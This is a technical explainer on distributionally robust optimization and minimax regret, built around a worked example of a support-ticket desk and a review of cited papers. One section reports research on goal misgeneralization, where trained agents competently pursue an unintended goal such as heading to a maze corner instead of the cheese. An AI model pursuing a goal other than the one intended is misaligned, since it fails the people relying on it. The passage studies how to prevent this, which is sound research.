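The geometric mean is over the sample. For the invented classifier with a 10% error rate, a radius of 0.05 gives a worst-case error of 22.0%. Swapping the arguments gives 20.7%.

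The main result assumes a known, finite list of possible outcomes and independent samples from an unchanging distribution. Van Parys and colleagues also study continuous outcomes, which are harder to analyze. Because the radius stays fixed as the sample grows, the probability of disappointment keeps falling, but the estimate generally stays above the true loss even with unlimited data. An analyst who accepts a constant 5% chance of disappointment can instead shrink the radius as the sample grows.

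The result is also about large samples. For a finite sample, Van Parys and colleagues prove that the probability of disappointment is at most (n + 1)^d e^(−rn), where d is now the number of possible outcomes. For 200 tickets and two outcomes, 95% confidence then requires a radius of 0.068, which allows shares of up to 0.48, worse than Hoeffding's limit of 0.396. But for a yes-or-no outcome, another classical inequality, Chernoff's bound, removes the factor (n + 1)^d, so a radius of 0.015 is enough for an upper limit, which falls to 0.383. The KL ball may have the best possible rate, but its usefulness at a given sample size depends on the inequality used to set its radius.

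Van Parys and colleagues prove the same optimality when the analyst also uses the estimate to choose a model. Choosing the model with the lowest of many estimates tends to favour models whose losses happen to be lower in the sample than in the true distribution, a problem known as the optimizer's curse.

### Shaping the set to the decision

A ball limits how far the true distribution can be from the sample in every direction, although only some directions raise the loss. Schuurmans and Patrinos instead limit the one direction that matters most for a provisional decision. Their method splits the data in two. The first part selects the model with the lowest average loss and records its loss v(z) for each possible outcome z. The second part gives an upper confidence limit a for the average of v, and the set is

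U = { P : E_P[v(Z)] ≤ a }

The final model has the lowest worst-case loss on U. Its worst-case loss is at most a, because the provisional model already achieves a.

Splitting the data avoids using the same observations both to select the model and to validate it. Schuurmans and Patrinos suggest putting about 1% of the data in the first part when the sample is very small, rising towards 80% for large samples. They report that the resulting decisions were substantially less conservative than those of existing methods with the same guarantee.

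The ticket desk doesn't need to split its sample to bound the current model's loss, because it fixed that model before labelling the tickets. Each ticket's Brier loss is either 0.81 or 0.01, and the sample average is 0.25. Hoeffding's one-sided margin is 0.80 × √(ln 20/400), or 0.069, which gives an upper limit of 0.319. The two-sided interval has an upper limit of 0.327.

This set includes every share from 0 to about 0.387. The missing lower limit doesn't affect the bound, because the current model's loss rises with the share. But the set would be a poor choice for comparing models, because the lower end matters there too, and the set includes shares near zero that the 200 tickets make very implausible.

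In *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets*, Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues (2025) learn the shape of a transport ball from the loss. Their algorithm repeatedly solves the robust problem and adjusts the cost of moving probability in different directions to lower the worst-case loss. Left unchecked, these adjustments could shrink the set until it excludes the true distribution, and the experiments indicated that this may happen.

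To prevent this, the algorithm repeatedly resamples the data with replacement and requires a chosen fraction of the resampled distributions, such as 90%, to lie within the radius of the original sample. In portfolio experiments with 50 true distributions and ten datasets from each, the learned sets made decisions less conservative on average, with larger improvements for smaller samples. The true distribution usually stayed inside the set, but Ohnemus and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee that it will. Resampling can't reveal a kind of case that the original sample missed, and here the same data also determine the set's shape.

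### Correcting a model's predictions or refitting it

A set can also be too large because its centre is wrong. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) gives a method for correcting the centre without retraining the underlying model. The method applies to models that predict a whole distribution for a numerical outcome, such as the length of a power cut.

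For each case in a held-out sample, the method calculates the probability the model gave to outcomes no higher than the actual one. If the model is right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If 30% of them are above 0.90, the model puts too little probability on high outcomes. The method estimates this pattern for each kind of input and converts it into a map that corrects predicted outcomes. It then applies the map to every distribution in a Wasserstein ball, which moves the ball's centre and changes the distance measure used to define it.

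For coverage of at least 1 − α, the radius is

(range of outcomes) × [ r_n + √(ln(4/α)/(2m)) ]

where r_n bounds the error in the estimated pattern and m is the number of simulated outcomes that represent the model's prediction. With outcomes between 0 and 48 hours, α = 0.05 and m = 10,000, the second term adds about 0.7 hours, and more simulation can reduce it cheaply. The first term depends on the amount of held-out data and is harder to determine. Zhou and colleagues estimate it by resampling, with an allowance for smoothing error, so in practice the guarantee is only as good as that estimate.

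They compare this correction with refitting the model on newer data. If the model's family can't represent the true distribution, refitting converges on another member of the family. For instance, a normal distribution can match the mean and variance of data with two peaks, but not the peaks. To contain the truth, a Wasserstein ball around the refitted model needs a radius at least as large as the remaining distance, however much data the analyst collects.

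The comparison used a normal model with constant variance on four kinds of synthetic data, with 100 repetitions each. When the true distribution was also normal and had only shifted, refitting became competitive with the correction at large sample sizes. Refitting did not catch up when the variance changed for some inputs, the distribution had a heavier tail, or there was a rare group of very high outcomes. In the last case, correcting both the centre and the distance worked much better than correcting the centre alone.

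Zhou and colleagues also used records of power cuts in Indianapolis from 2014 to 2024. The original model used data from 2014 to 2016, and the test then simulated monthly decisions from January 2017. One competitor refitted the same type of model each month on all earlier records. The corrected versions had lower and more stable regret over most of the period, including for severe power cuts. (Regret here is the extra cost compared with knowing each power cut's duration in advance.)

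These results don't show that correction is better than retraining in general. The refitted models all stayed in their original families, and the one for power cuts was always fitted with old records included, so retraining with a different family or without the old records might have done better. The correction also needs recent labelled data and changes the predictions in use, so by a broad definition it is a form of retraining that leaves the original model in place. It would help the ticket desk little, because a single probability can match any share of specialist tickets.

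### Sampling error and future change

A sample supports conclusions about the distribution it came from, which may not be the one the model will face. Suppose the desk had labelled 2,000 tickets when it built the current model and found a share of 0.10. Hoeffding's interval would have been 0.07 to 0.13. If the share has since risen to 0.30, that interval no longer contains it, and labelling two million tickets back then would have given a narrower interval that also excluded 0.30.

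To cover future tickets, the desk has to assume a limit on how fast the share can change. If it moves by at most 0.02 a month, the interval for six months from now is about 0.08 to 0.52, and the current model's worst-case Brier loss rises from 0.33 to about 0.42. Labelling 20,000 recent tickets instead of 200 would cut the sampling margin to 0.01, but the interval would still be 0.17 to 0.43. More labels reduce only the sampling margin, so they help less once most of the uncertainty is about future change.

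A single Wasserstein radius can cover both sources of uncertainty. In the theorem by Azizian and colleagues, let ρ_n be the part of the radius that sampling error uses up, and ρ the radius the analyst chooses. The bound then holds with high probability for every distribution within

√(ρ(ρ − ρ_n))

of the one that produced the sample. If ρ_n is 0.02, a radius of 0.05 covers later shifts of up to about 0.039, and a radius of 0.10 covers shifts of up to about 0.089. A larger sample reduces ρ_n, but the analyst still has to decide how large a shift to allow for.

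Past changes are the obvious guide to how large the set should be. In the power-cut study, Zhou and colleagues set each method's radius using the previous 12 months, aiming for 90% coverage. This lets the radius grow after a turbulent year. It also assumes that next month's change will resemble those of the past year, and it can't respond to a new kind of change until after the first misses. Twelve months is also a short record, since 90% coverage allows only one miss in that time. A desk that knows about a coming product launch should add that to its estimate, because the old tickets don't reflect it.

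### When the truth lies outside the set

A set that misses the true distribution doesn't always make the bound useless. If the true distribution P is within total variation distance t of some distribution in U, then

R(P, f) ≤ worst-case loss on U + t × (highest loss − lowest loss)

For example, if the true share is 0.45 and the desk's set ends at 0.40, t is 0.05. The current model's Brier losses differ by 0.80, so its expected loss can exceed the worst case of 0.33 by at most 0.04. Its expected loss is exactly 0.37, which equals this upper bound. For Wasserstein distance with p = 1, the extra term is that distance multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of the loss.

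The same reasoning applies to new kinds of cases. If they make up 3% of cases, the other 97% follow a distribution in U, and no loss exceeds 1, then the expected loss is at most 0.03 above the worst-case expected loss over U. This holds even if the KL divergence from a distribution in U is infinite.

Log loss offers much less protection. If the share is 0.45 instead of 0.40, expected log loss rises by about 0.11 for a model that predicts 0.10 and by about 0.35 for a model that predicts 0.001. Keeping every predicted probability above a small minimum caps the extra loss.

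The bound can still hold when the set misses the truth. At a share of 0.15, which is also outside the desk's set, the current model's expected loss is 0.13, well below the bound.

### The charge of excessive caution

Critics argue that worst-case methods guard against distributions that will never occur in practice. Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, point out that, for many popular sets, the worst distribution puts all its probability on a few points. In Scarf's newsvendor problem, it has only two possible levels of demand. Tsang and Shehadeh also note that researchers don't agree on how to measure conservatism. Some judge it by the size of the set, others by the worst-case value.

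An odd worst-case distribution doesn't prove that the bound is too high, because a more realistic distribution may have nearly the same expected loss. At the ticket desk, every distribution with a share of 0.40 gives the current model a loss of 0.33, even if its tickets look ordinary. The oddness is a stronger objection to the bound if excluding the odd distributions would lower the worst-case loss substantially. The analyst can test this by adding a plausible restriction, such as a single peak, and recalculating the worst case.

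Some caution comes only from using a loose bound. If the true share is near 0.30, Hoeffding's 95% interval for 200 tickets contains it about 99.7% of the time, according to the normal approximation. The exact binomial interval removes most of this excess coverage without any new assumption.

Tsang and Shehadeh propose minimizing a weighted average of the loss on the sample and the worst-case loss, which they prove is equivalent to using a smaller ambiguity set. With equal weights, the current model has a weighted average of (0.25 + 0.33)/2 = 0.29, which is its worst-case loss for shares between 0.25 and 0.35. By the normal approximation, an interval this wide contains the true share about 88% of the time, so the desk would be accepting less coverage in return for a lower loss figure, which may be sensible if it does so deliberately. Tsang and Shehadeh also prove that, under mild conditions,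 some weight makes the estimate of the lowest achievable loss unbiased, but that weight depends on the true distribution, which the desk doesn't know.

The remaining caution reflects what the desk doesn't know, and only more data or stronger assumptions can reduce it. Caution about the loss can still lead the desk to pay for a new model that barely lowers that loss, as would happen at a share of 0.20.

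## A lower worst case is not a guaranteed gain

If the ticket desk replaces its prediction of 0.10 with the minimax prediction of 0.40, its worst-case Brier loss falls by 0.09 per ticket, from 0.33 to 0.24. Its expected loss under the true distribution can still rise. If the true share of specialist tickets is 0.20, the switch raises expected loss from 0.17 to 0.20, and the desk has also paid for retraining.

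### What "worst-case gain" can mean

The gain from replacing the current model f₀ with a retrained model f₁ depends on the distribution:

G(P) = R(P, f₀) − R(P, f₁)

The phrase "worst-case gain" could then refer to three different quantities:

- The **guaranteed gain** is the smallest value of G(P) over U. If it is negative, its size is the most harm the replacement could do.
- The **largest possible gain** is the largest value of G(P) over U.
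- The **reduction in worst-case loss** is the worst-case loss of f₀ minus the worst-case loss of f₁. It may compare the current model's loss under one distribution with the retrained model's loss under another.

The reduction in worst-case loss always lies between the guaranteed gain and the largest possible gain. To see why, take any P in U:

R(P, f₀) = R(P, f₁) + G(P) ≤ worst-case loss of f₁ + largest possible gain

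The right side doesn't depend on P, so it is also at least as large as the worst-case loss of f₀. The reduction is therefore no more than the largest possible gain. Similarly,

R(P, f₁) = R(P, f₀) − G(P) ≤ worst-case loss of f₀ − guaranteed gain

so the worst-case loss of f₁ can't exceed the right side either, and the reduction is at least the guaranteed gain. Together,

guaranteed gain ≤ reduction in worst-case loss ≤ largest possible gain

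The proof requires both worst-case losses to be finite, but U doesn't have to be convex.

Lowering the worst-case loss is therefore necessary for a positive guaranteed gain, but not sufficient, as the prediction of 0.40 shows. If the same distribution is the worst case for both models, the reduction in worst-case loss equals the gain under that distribution, but the gain under other distributions could be much smaller or negative.

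The inequality applies to exact worst-case losses. The difference between two loose upper bounds can be almost any number. Suppose the desk had a loose bound of 0.40 for its current model, then retrained it, got an identical model, and calculated the exact worst case as 0.33. The desk would wrongly attribute a reduction of 0.07 to retraining.

### Fixed replacements for the ticket model

With Brier loss, changing the prediction from 0.10 to q gives a gain of

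(q − 0.10)(2θ − q − 0.10)

For q above 0.10, this is positive only if the true share θ is above the midpoint between the old and new predictions. Changing the prediction to 0.40, for example, lowers the expected loss only if θ is above 0.25. The table gives the results for shares from 0.20 to 0.40.

| New prediction | Worst-case loss | Reduction in worst-case loss | Guaranteed gain | Largest possible gain | Largest excess loss |
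|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Predictions of 0.30 and 0.50 have the same worst-case loss, so a team that looked only at that column would have no reason to prefer either. Yet 0.30 never does worse than the current model, while 0.50 could raise the expected loss by 0.08. With a prediction of 0.60, the worst-case loss falls by 0.01, but the expected loss could rise by 0.15, because the current model does worst at a share of 0.40 and the new one at 0.20.

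Three of these predictions are each best by a different criterion, and the choice depends on what the desk values.

The prediction 0.40 minimizes the worst-case loss. It suits a desk that cares about its total loss, including any part that no one could have avoided. If a contract required an expected loss of at most 0.245 at every plausible share, the desk would need a prediction between about 0.33 and 0.47, so 0.30 would break the contract.

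If a desk wants its loss to be close to the lowest achievable whatever the share is, it should choose 0.30, which minimizes the largest excess loss. This would make sense if managers later compared the desk's results with those of someone who had known the share.

The prediction 0.20 has the largest guaranteed gain because it is the plausible share closest to the current prediction. It suits a desk that must show a change will be an improvement, and would rather forgo a possible gain of 0.08 or 0.09 than risk gaining nothing or doing harm.

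A manager who considered all shares from 0.20 to 0.40 equally likely would choose 0.30, which has an average gain of 0.04. Choosing either 0.20 or 0.40 gives an average gain of 0.03, but only 0.40 can do harm.

### Minimax regret

The rule that selects 0.30 is minimax regret, which minimizes the largest excess loss. The case for it is that a worst-case loss may come from a distribution that is hard for every model. At a share of 0.40, for example, 0.24 of any constant prediction's expected loss is unavoidable, and excess loss excludes that part.

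Grünwald and Dawid observe that minimizing the largest excess loss is more natural than minimizing the worst-case loss in many statistical problems. They replace loss with excess loss in the game and show that their minimax theorems broadly still hold. In the ticket example, if the adversary chooses a share of 0.20 or 0.40 by tossing a fair coin, the lowest possible average excess loss is 0.21 − (0.16 + 0.24)/2 = 0.01, at a prediction of 0.30. A prediction's largest excess loss is at least its average, so no prediction can have a largest excess loss below 0.01, and 0.30 has exactly 0.01. With log loss, the same approach gives a prediction of about 0.297 and a largest excess loss of about 0.024.

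Minimax regret doesn't guarantee a gain either. The gain equals the difference between the two models' excess losses, because the Bayes risk is the same for both and cancels. By the same proof as before, the reduction in the largest excess loss lies between the guaranteed gain and the largest possible gain. The prediction 0.30 avoids harm here only because of where the desk's range starts. If the share could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.45, minimax regret would still select 0.30, but switching to it would raise the expected loss by 0.02 at a share of 0.15.

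### Choosing between models with different noise

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example in which minimizing the worst-case loss leads to a bad choice. The task is to estimate the mean of a quantity under squared error, choosing between two estimates, 0.3 and 0.6. The quantity is always 0.1 under the first distribution, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability under the second.

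| Estimate | Loss if always 0.1 | Loss if 0 or 1 | Worst-case loss | Largest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The second distribution has a variance of 0.25, which no estimate can remove, and this makes it the worst case for both estimates. The worst-case criterion therefore selects 0.6, which has a slightly lower loss under the second distribution but a much higher loss under the first. Retraining that changed the estimate from 0.3 to 0.6 would reduce the worst-case loss by 0.03, but the guaranteed gain would be −0.21.

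Agarwal and Zhang measure excess loss against the best model in a chosen class, whose loss may be higher than the Bayes risk. They prove that if no candidate distribution makes any case more than B times as likely as it was in training, the largest excess loss of a model trained on n examples is within about B/√n of the lowest possible in the class. The theorem assumes losses between 0 and 1 and a finite list of candidate distributions, and the error bound also grows with the complexity of the model class.

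For squared error and a convex class, the error term shrinks at the faster rate of B/n if some model in the class has almost no excess loss on any of the distributions. Under the same assumptions, in some problems the gap between the worst-case loss reached by training for it and the optimal worst-case loss can't shrink faster than about 1/√n. The difference between two models' losses on the same examples tends to vary less than either loss alone, so estimating it takes fewer examples.

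The idea is older than these results. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) cites a 2007 article by Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro on a minimax regret classifier for imprecise class distributions. That problem is much like the ticket desk's.

### Regret over Wasserstein balls

Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, distinguish two kinds of regret. Ex-ante regret, the excess loss used here, compares a decision with the best one for someone who knows the distribution, while ex-post regret compares it with the best one for someone who knows each outcome. Someone who knew each ticket's outcome would have a Brier loss of zero, so ex-post regret equals the whole loss, and minimizing its worst case gives 0.40 again.

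The paper's main example is a newsvendor who buys newspapers for 0.10 each and sells them for 2. Demand is roughly normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball of radius 10 with p = 2. The example compares three ways of choosing how many newspapers to order from a sample of 1,000 demands.

| Criterion | Order | Worst-case profit | Best-case profit | Largest regret |
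|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average profit on the sample | 116.64 | 167.36 | 206.08 | 6.02 |
| Worst-case profit | 111.57 | 167.57 | 204.55 | 8.77 |
| Largest regret | 125.48 | 166.55 | 206.39 | 3.07 |

An unsold paper costs 0.10, but a missed sale costs 1.90 in lost profit. Ordering more is therefore a cheap way to limit regret. As the radius grows, the minimax regret order rises, whereas the order that maximizes worst-case profit falls.

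Switching from the ordinary order to the one with the best worst-case profit raises that profit by 0.21. But under the distribution where the new order has a regret of 8.77, the ordinary order's regret is at most 6.02, so switching would lower expected profit by at least 2.75, about 13 times the worst-case gain.

Minimax regret doesn't always call for a special training method. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that if the loss is smooth and the best decision for the reference distribution is unique, that decision's largest regret grows more slowly than the radius at first. Ordinary training is then nearly optimal for small shifts. For losses that are jointly quadratic in the decision and the data, it is exactly optimal at every radius. The ticket desk's result fits this pattern, since fitting a constant to the reference share of 0.30 also gives the minimax regret prediction. (The theorem itself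 requires outcomes that can take any real value.)

Linear regression is different because its loss multiplies the coefficients by the inputs and so isn't jointly quadratic. In *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, Nietert and Kuhn (2026) study regression with several outputs when the training and deployment distributions may be up to ε apart. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is proportional to κε², where κ is larger when the coefficients are large or when the noise is large compared with the weakest input. Minimax regret attains this rate, and so does a simpler method that penalizes the largest factor by which the fitted coefficients can stretch an input.

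Ordinary least squares can have unlimited regret in this setting, because a small change to the training data can make an input nearly constant and so inflate its coefficient. For κ of at least 2 and at least as many inputs as outputs, training for the worst-case loss can have a regret larger than the best rate by a factor of about the square root of the number of outputs. The cause is again noise that no model can remove, which cancels from the regret but still affects which coefficients minimize the worst-case loss. With only a few outputs, training for the worst-case loss attains the best rate too.

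In simulations with 20 to 400 variables, regret grew with dimension for worst-case training, as predicted, but stayed roughly level for the other two robust methods. The simulations followed the construction behind the theory, so they don't show how often such cases arise in practice. When Nietert and Kuhn used a radius far larger than the true shift, ordinary least squares did best.

### Regret in training agents

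*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the criterion to address goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent acts competently in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In one task, a simulated mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, the mouse can learn to go to that corner rather than to the cheese.

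Ordinary training may not correct a mouse that always goes to the corner instead of looking for the cheese. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in only 1% of mazes, this mouse loses at most 0.01 in average reward, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum could produce it. But its regret is high in the mazes where it misses the cheese, so an adversary looking for high regret would select more of those mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within 0.01 of the minimax regret would be within 0.01 of the best average reward under any mix of the possible mazes. The proof assumes that the agent can see which maze it is in, and the guarantee can be much weaker if it can't.

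The experiments tested the idea on three tasks. In the second, the misleading cue was a dish that usually held the cheese. In the third, the agent had to collect keys to open chests but could learn to collect keys for their own sake. The share of training mazes that exposed the wrong goal ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines. After training, each agent was tested on 256 mazes, most of which separated the two goals.

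Ordinary training on random mazes prevented the wrong goal once these revealing mazes made up about 10% of the mazes in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares. Training with the most flexible adversary was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero when the adversary was given the exact best reward for each maze. But when it estimated the best reward from the agent's own attempts, training did worse than ordinary training in the key task, because high rewards were hard to reach by chance there, which biased the estimates.

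The researchers also tried adversaries that minimized the agent's reward instead of maximizing its regret. In the corner task, typically about 80% of the mazes these adversaries stored were unsolvable, compared with 18% of randomly generated mazes with cheese in the corner. An unsolvable maze has the lowest possible reward but zero regret, because no agent could do better. Agents trained with these adversaries performed badly even in ordinary mazes. These are small simulated worlds, but the results clearly show that a worst-case criterion can focus training on cases where no model can improve.

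*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) applies regret to language models. Developers often train these models to get high scores from a reward model, which imitates human ratings imperfectly, so the uncertainty here is about the scores. Suppose three answers score 1.0, 0.8 and 0, and the true scores may differ from these by a total of up to 1. Maximizing the worst-case score gives the first two answers a probability of 50% each. By the paper's formula, minimizing the largest regret gives them 60% and 40%, which keeps some preference for the higher-scoring answer.

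The experiment used a separate reward model as a stand-in for true quality. The regret method reached a peak score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard training methods and 0.79 for the worst-case method. So the worst-case method's caution did more harm than good, at least by this measure.

### Objections to minimax regret

The most practical objection to minimax regret is that it requires the lowest achievable loss for every distribution in U. For the tickets this loss is θ(1 − θ), but for a large model someone may have to train a separate model for each candidate distribution. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm first trains these separate models, then repeatedly trains on a weighted mix of the distributions, giving more weight to those with high excess loss. With ten distributions and B = 2, their bound guarantees an optimization error of 0.01 after about 370,000 rounds of training,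 although far fewer may be enough in practice. For Wasserstein balls, Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that calculating the largest regret of even a single decision is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance.

Some problems have enough structure to avoid this difficulty. Computing the newsvendor's regret takes only two one-dimensional searches, and Nietert and Kuhn derive an exact convex formulation for linear regression. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal LQR with Common Stage-Law Ambiguity* (2026) gives a tractable version for a class of control problems with many stages. In other problems, the best losses have to be estimated, and biased estimates can cause failures like the one in the key task.

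Another objection is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others. An example from Agarwal and Zhang, with a value of 0.01 filled in for a small constant, has three models and two distributions:

| Model | Loss under P₁ | Loss under P₂ | Largest regret, all three available | Largest regret without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | not available |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
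| C | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

Minimax regret selects B when all three are available. Agarwal and Zhang reasonably consider C the better choice, since it is only 0.01 worse than B under P₁ and 0.50 better under P₂. If the team removes A, minimax regret selects C. Minimizing the worst-case loss selects C either way.

One reply is that A shows the loss under P₁ is avoidable. This is only partly convincing, since A avoids that loss by doing very badly under P₂. A stronger reply is to measure regret against the Bayes risk, which depends on the distribution and the loss but not on the list of candidates, so adding a model can't change the ranking of the others. But the Bayes risk is usually even harder to estimate than the best loss on a list, and it may be far below the loss of any available model.

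Regret also ignores the unavoidable loss, which matters when deciding whether to use a model at all. A desk that could send every ticket to a person for a fixed fee would need to know the total loss. The unavoidable loss is the same for the current model and a retrained one, so comparing them directly doesn't require the Bayes risk, and other candidates can't affect the result. However, the replacement with the largest guaranteed gain depends on the current model. If the desk now predicted 0.50 instead of 0.10, that replacement would be 0.40 instead of 0.20.

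## How a guaranteed gain is derived

For either current prediction, the best replacement is the plausible share closest to it. The same rule works for much more complicated forecasts. Let P₀ be the current prediction, written as a distribution over outcomes, and let d(P, Q) be the excess loss from predicting Q when P is true. For a proper loss, this is the divergence that belongs to the loss. The projection of P₀ onto the ambiguity set U is the member P* for which d(P*, P₀) is smallest. If U is closed and convex and contains the true distribution, then under mild conditions

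gain from replacing P₀ with P* ≥ d(P*, P₀)

whichever member of U is true. An analyst can calculate the right-hand side without knowing the true distribution.

### A proof for squared error

With Brier loss, d(P, Q) is ‖P − Q‖², the squared distance between the true probabilities P and the forecast Q. The Bayes risk cancels when we compare two forecasts, so the gain from replacing P₀ with P* is ‖P − P₀‖² − ‖P − P*‖².

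Take any P in U and mix a little of it into the projection: P_t = (1 − t)P* + tP. Because U is convex, it contains P_t, which therefore can't be closer to P₀ than P* is:

0 ≤ ‖P_t − P₀‖² − ‖P* − P₀‖² = 2t(P − P*)·(P* − P₀) + t²‖P − P*‖²

Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero gives (P − P*)·(P* − P₀) ≥ 0. Now expand the current forecast's excess loss:

‖P − P₀‖² = ‖P − P*‖² + ‖P* − P₀‖² + 2(P − P*)·(P* − P₀)

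The last term is at least zero, so the gain is at least ‖P* − P₀‖², as claimed.

Mathematicians call this the Pythagorean inequality, because it becomes Pythagoras' theorem when the three points form a right angle at P*. *Potential-Function Proofs for First-Order Methods* (Bansal and Gupta, 2019) proves it geometrically. A flat surface through P* has P₀ on one side and all of U on the other, so the angle at P* can't be less than 90 degrees.

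For the tickets, P₀ is 0.10 and P* is 0.20, so the guaranteed gain is (0.20 − 0.10)² = 0.01, which matches the earlier table of replacements.

The result is more useful when there are several outcomes. Suppose the desk has hardware and software specialists and currently forecasts that 90% of tickets need neither, 5% need hardware and 5% need software. It learns that between 20% and 40% now need a specialist, but not which kind. The projection is 80% neither, 10% hardware and 10% software. With squared error summed over all three outcomes, the guaranteed gain is 0.015. If exactly 20% of tickets need a specialist, the gain is 0.015 however those tickets divide between hardware and software.

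### The log-loss version

For log loss, the divergence is KL(P, P₀), with the true distribution first. Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, proved that a member P* of a convex set is the projection of P₀ exactly when

KL(P, P₀) ≥ KL(P, P*) + KL(P*, P₀)

for every P in the set. A projection exists if the set is closed in total variation and at least one member has a finite divergence from P₀. It is also unique.

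*Information Theory and Statistics* gives a short proof for a finite list of outcomes, using the same mixture P_t. Moving from P* towards P can't reduce the divergence from P₀, so its rate of change at t = 0 is at least zero:

Σ [P(z) − P*(z)] ln[P*(z)/P₀(z)] ≥ 0

The terms containing P(z) sum to KL(P, P₀) − KL(P, P*), which is the gain. The terms containing P*(z) sum to KL(P*, P₀), which is the guarantee. The proof also shows that if P₀ gives every outcome a positive probability, P* gives zero probability only to outcomes that are impossible under every member of the set. The corrected forecast therefore can't have an infinite log loss if the true distribution is in the set.

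For the tickets, changing 0.10 to 0.20 lowers the expected log loss by at least 0.044, and by 0.207 if the share is 0.40.

*Information Theory and Statistics* proves that the inequality becomes an equality if the set fixes the averages of some features and the list of outcomes is finite. The gain is then the same for every distribution in the set. Suppose the desk's forecast is that 80% of tickets need no specialist, 15% need one and 5% need two, and it learns that the average is now exactly 0.5 specialists per ticket. The projection is about 64%, 22% and 14%. Switching to it lowers expected log loss by 0.086 whether half the tickets need one specialist and the rest none, or a quarter need two and the rest none. The desk can therefore calculate its exact gain without knowing the distribution or its own expected loss.

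Equality also lets the desk correct a forecast in stages. If the desk later learns another average, projecting the corrected forecast gives the same result as starting again from the original. Csiszar warns that equality can fail for continuous data with infinitely many constraints, although the inequality still holds.

### A game on relative loss

Grünwald and Dawid derive a more general version from a game in which each model's loss is measured relative to the current model's:

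relative loss of f = loss of f − loss of f₀

The expected relative loss is the negative of the gain, so a modeller who minimizes the largest expected relative loss maximizes the guaranteed gain. If the adversary chooses the distribution P first, the modeller can use the best model for P and gain the current model's entire excess loss. The adversary therefore chooses the projection, which is the plausible distribution under which the current model has the least excess loss.

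Let D(P, f) be the excess loss of f under P. Grünwald and Dawid prove that, when these excess losses are finite, P* and f* form a saddle point of this game exactly when

D(P, f*) + D(P*, f₀) ≤ D(P, f₀)

for every P in U. The proof is short. At a saddle point, the adversary can't do better against f* than by choosing P*, so f* gains at least as much under any other P as it does under P*. Its gain under P* is D(P*, f₀), because f* is the best model there. Rearranging gives the inequality, and the same steps work in reverse. The ordinary minimax theorem then supplies conditions under which a saddle point exists.

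The game also explains why the prediction with the largest guaranteed gain usually differs from the one with the lowest worst-case loss. Grünwald and Dawid show that the two games have the same solutions if the current model has the same expected loss under every distribution in U. A prediction of 0.50 meets this condition because its Brier loss is always 0.25. If the desk's current prediction were 0.50, it would choose 0.40 by either criterion, with a guaranteed gain of 0.01. The actual current model's loss rises with the share, and the largest guaranteed gain comes from predicting 0.20, while the lowest worst-case loss comes from predicting 0.40.

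### Why no replacement can guarantee more

Under P*, the current model's excess loss is d(P*, P₀), and no replacement can reduce the loss by more than that. Therefore, no model has a larger guaranteed gain than the projection.

This limit applies even to a desk that learns the true share exactly before choosing its new prediction. Such a desk would gain (θ − 0.10)², which is 0.01 when the share is 0.20.

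| True share | Gain from predicting 0.20 | Gain from learning the share exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 0.25 | 0.0200 | 0.0225 |
| 0.30 | 0.0300 | 0.0400 |
| 0.40 | 0.0500 | 0.0900 |

Exact knowledge is worth much more when the share is high, but the desk can't count on that. Before it collects the information, it can guarantee a gain of only 0.01 either way.

New evidence can still raise the guarantee if it rules out the distributions closest to the current prediction. The exact binomial interval from the 200 labelled tickets runs from about 0.24 to 0.37. Predicting 0.24 then has a guaranteed gain of about 0.02, with 95% confidence. Lowering the upper end of the range from 0.40 to 0.37 doesn't affect the guarantee, which depends only on the plausible share nearest the current prediction.

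### When the premises fail

If the true distribution lies outside U, the gain can be smaller than the guarantee or even negative. Changing the prediction from 0.10 to 0.20 lowers the Brier loss by 0.17 on a ticket that needs a specialist and raises it by 0.03 on any other ticket. The expected gain is therefore zero when the share of tickets that need a specialist is 0.15, and at a share of 0.12 the change raises the expected loss by 0.006. If the true distribution is within total variation distance t of U, the gain is at least the guarantee minus t times the range of the gains on individual tickets. Here the range is 0.20, so the guaranteed gain of 0.01 falls to zero at t = 0.05.

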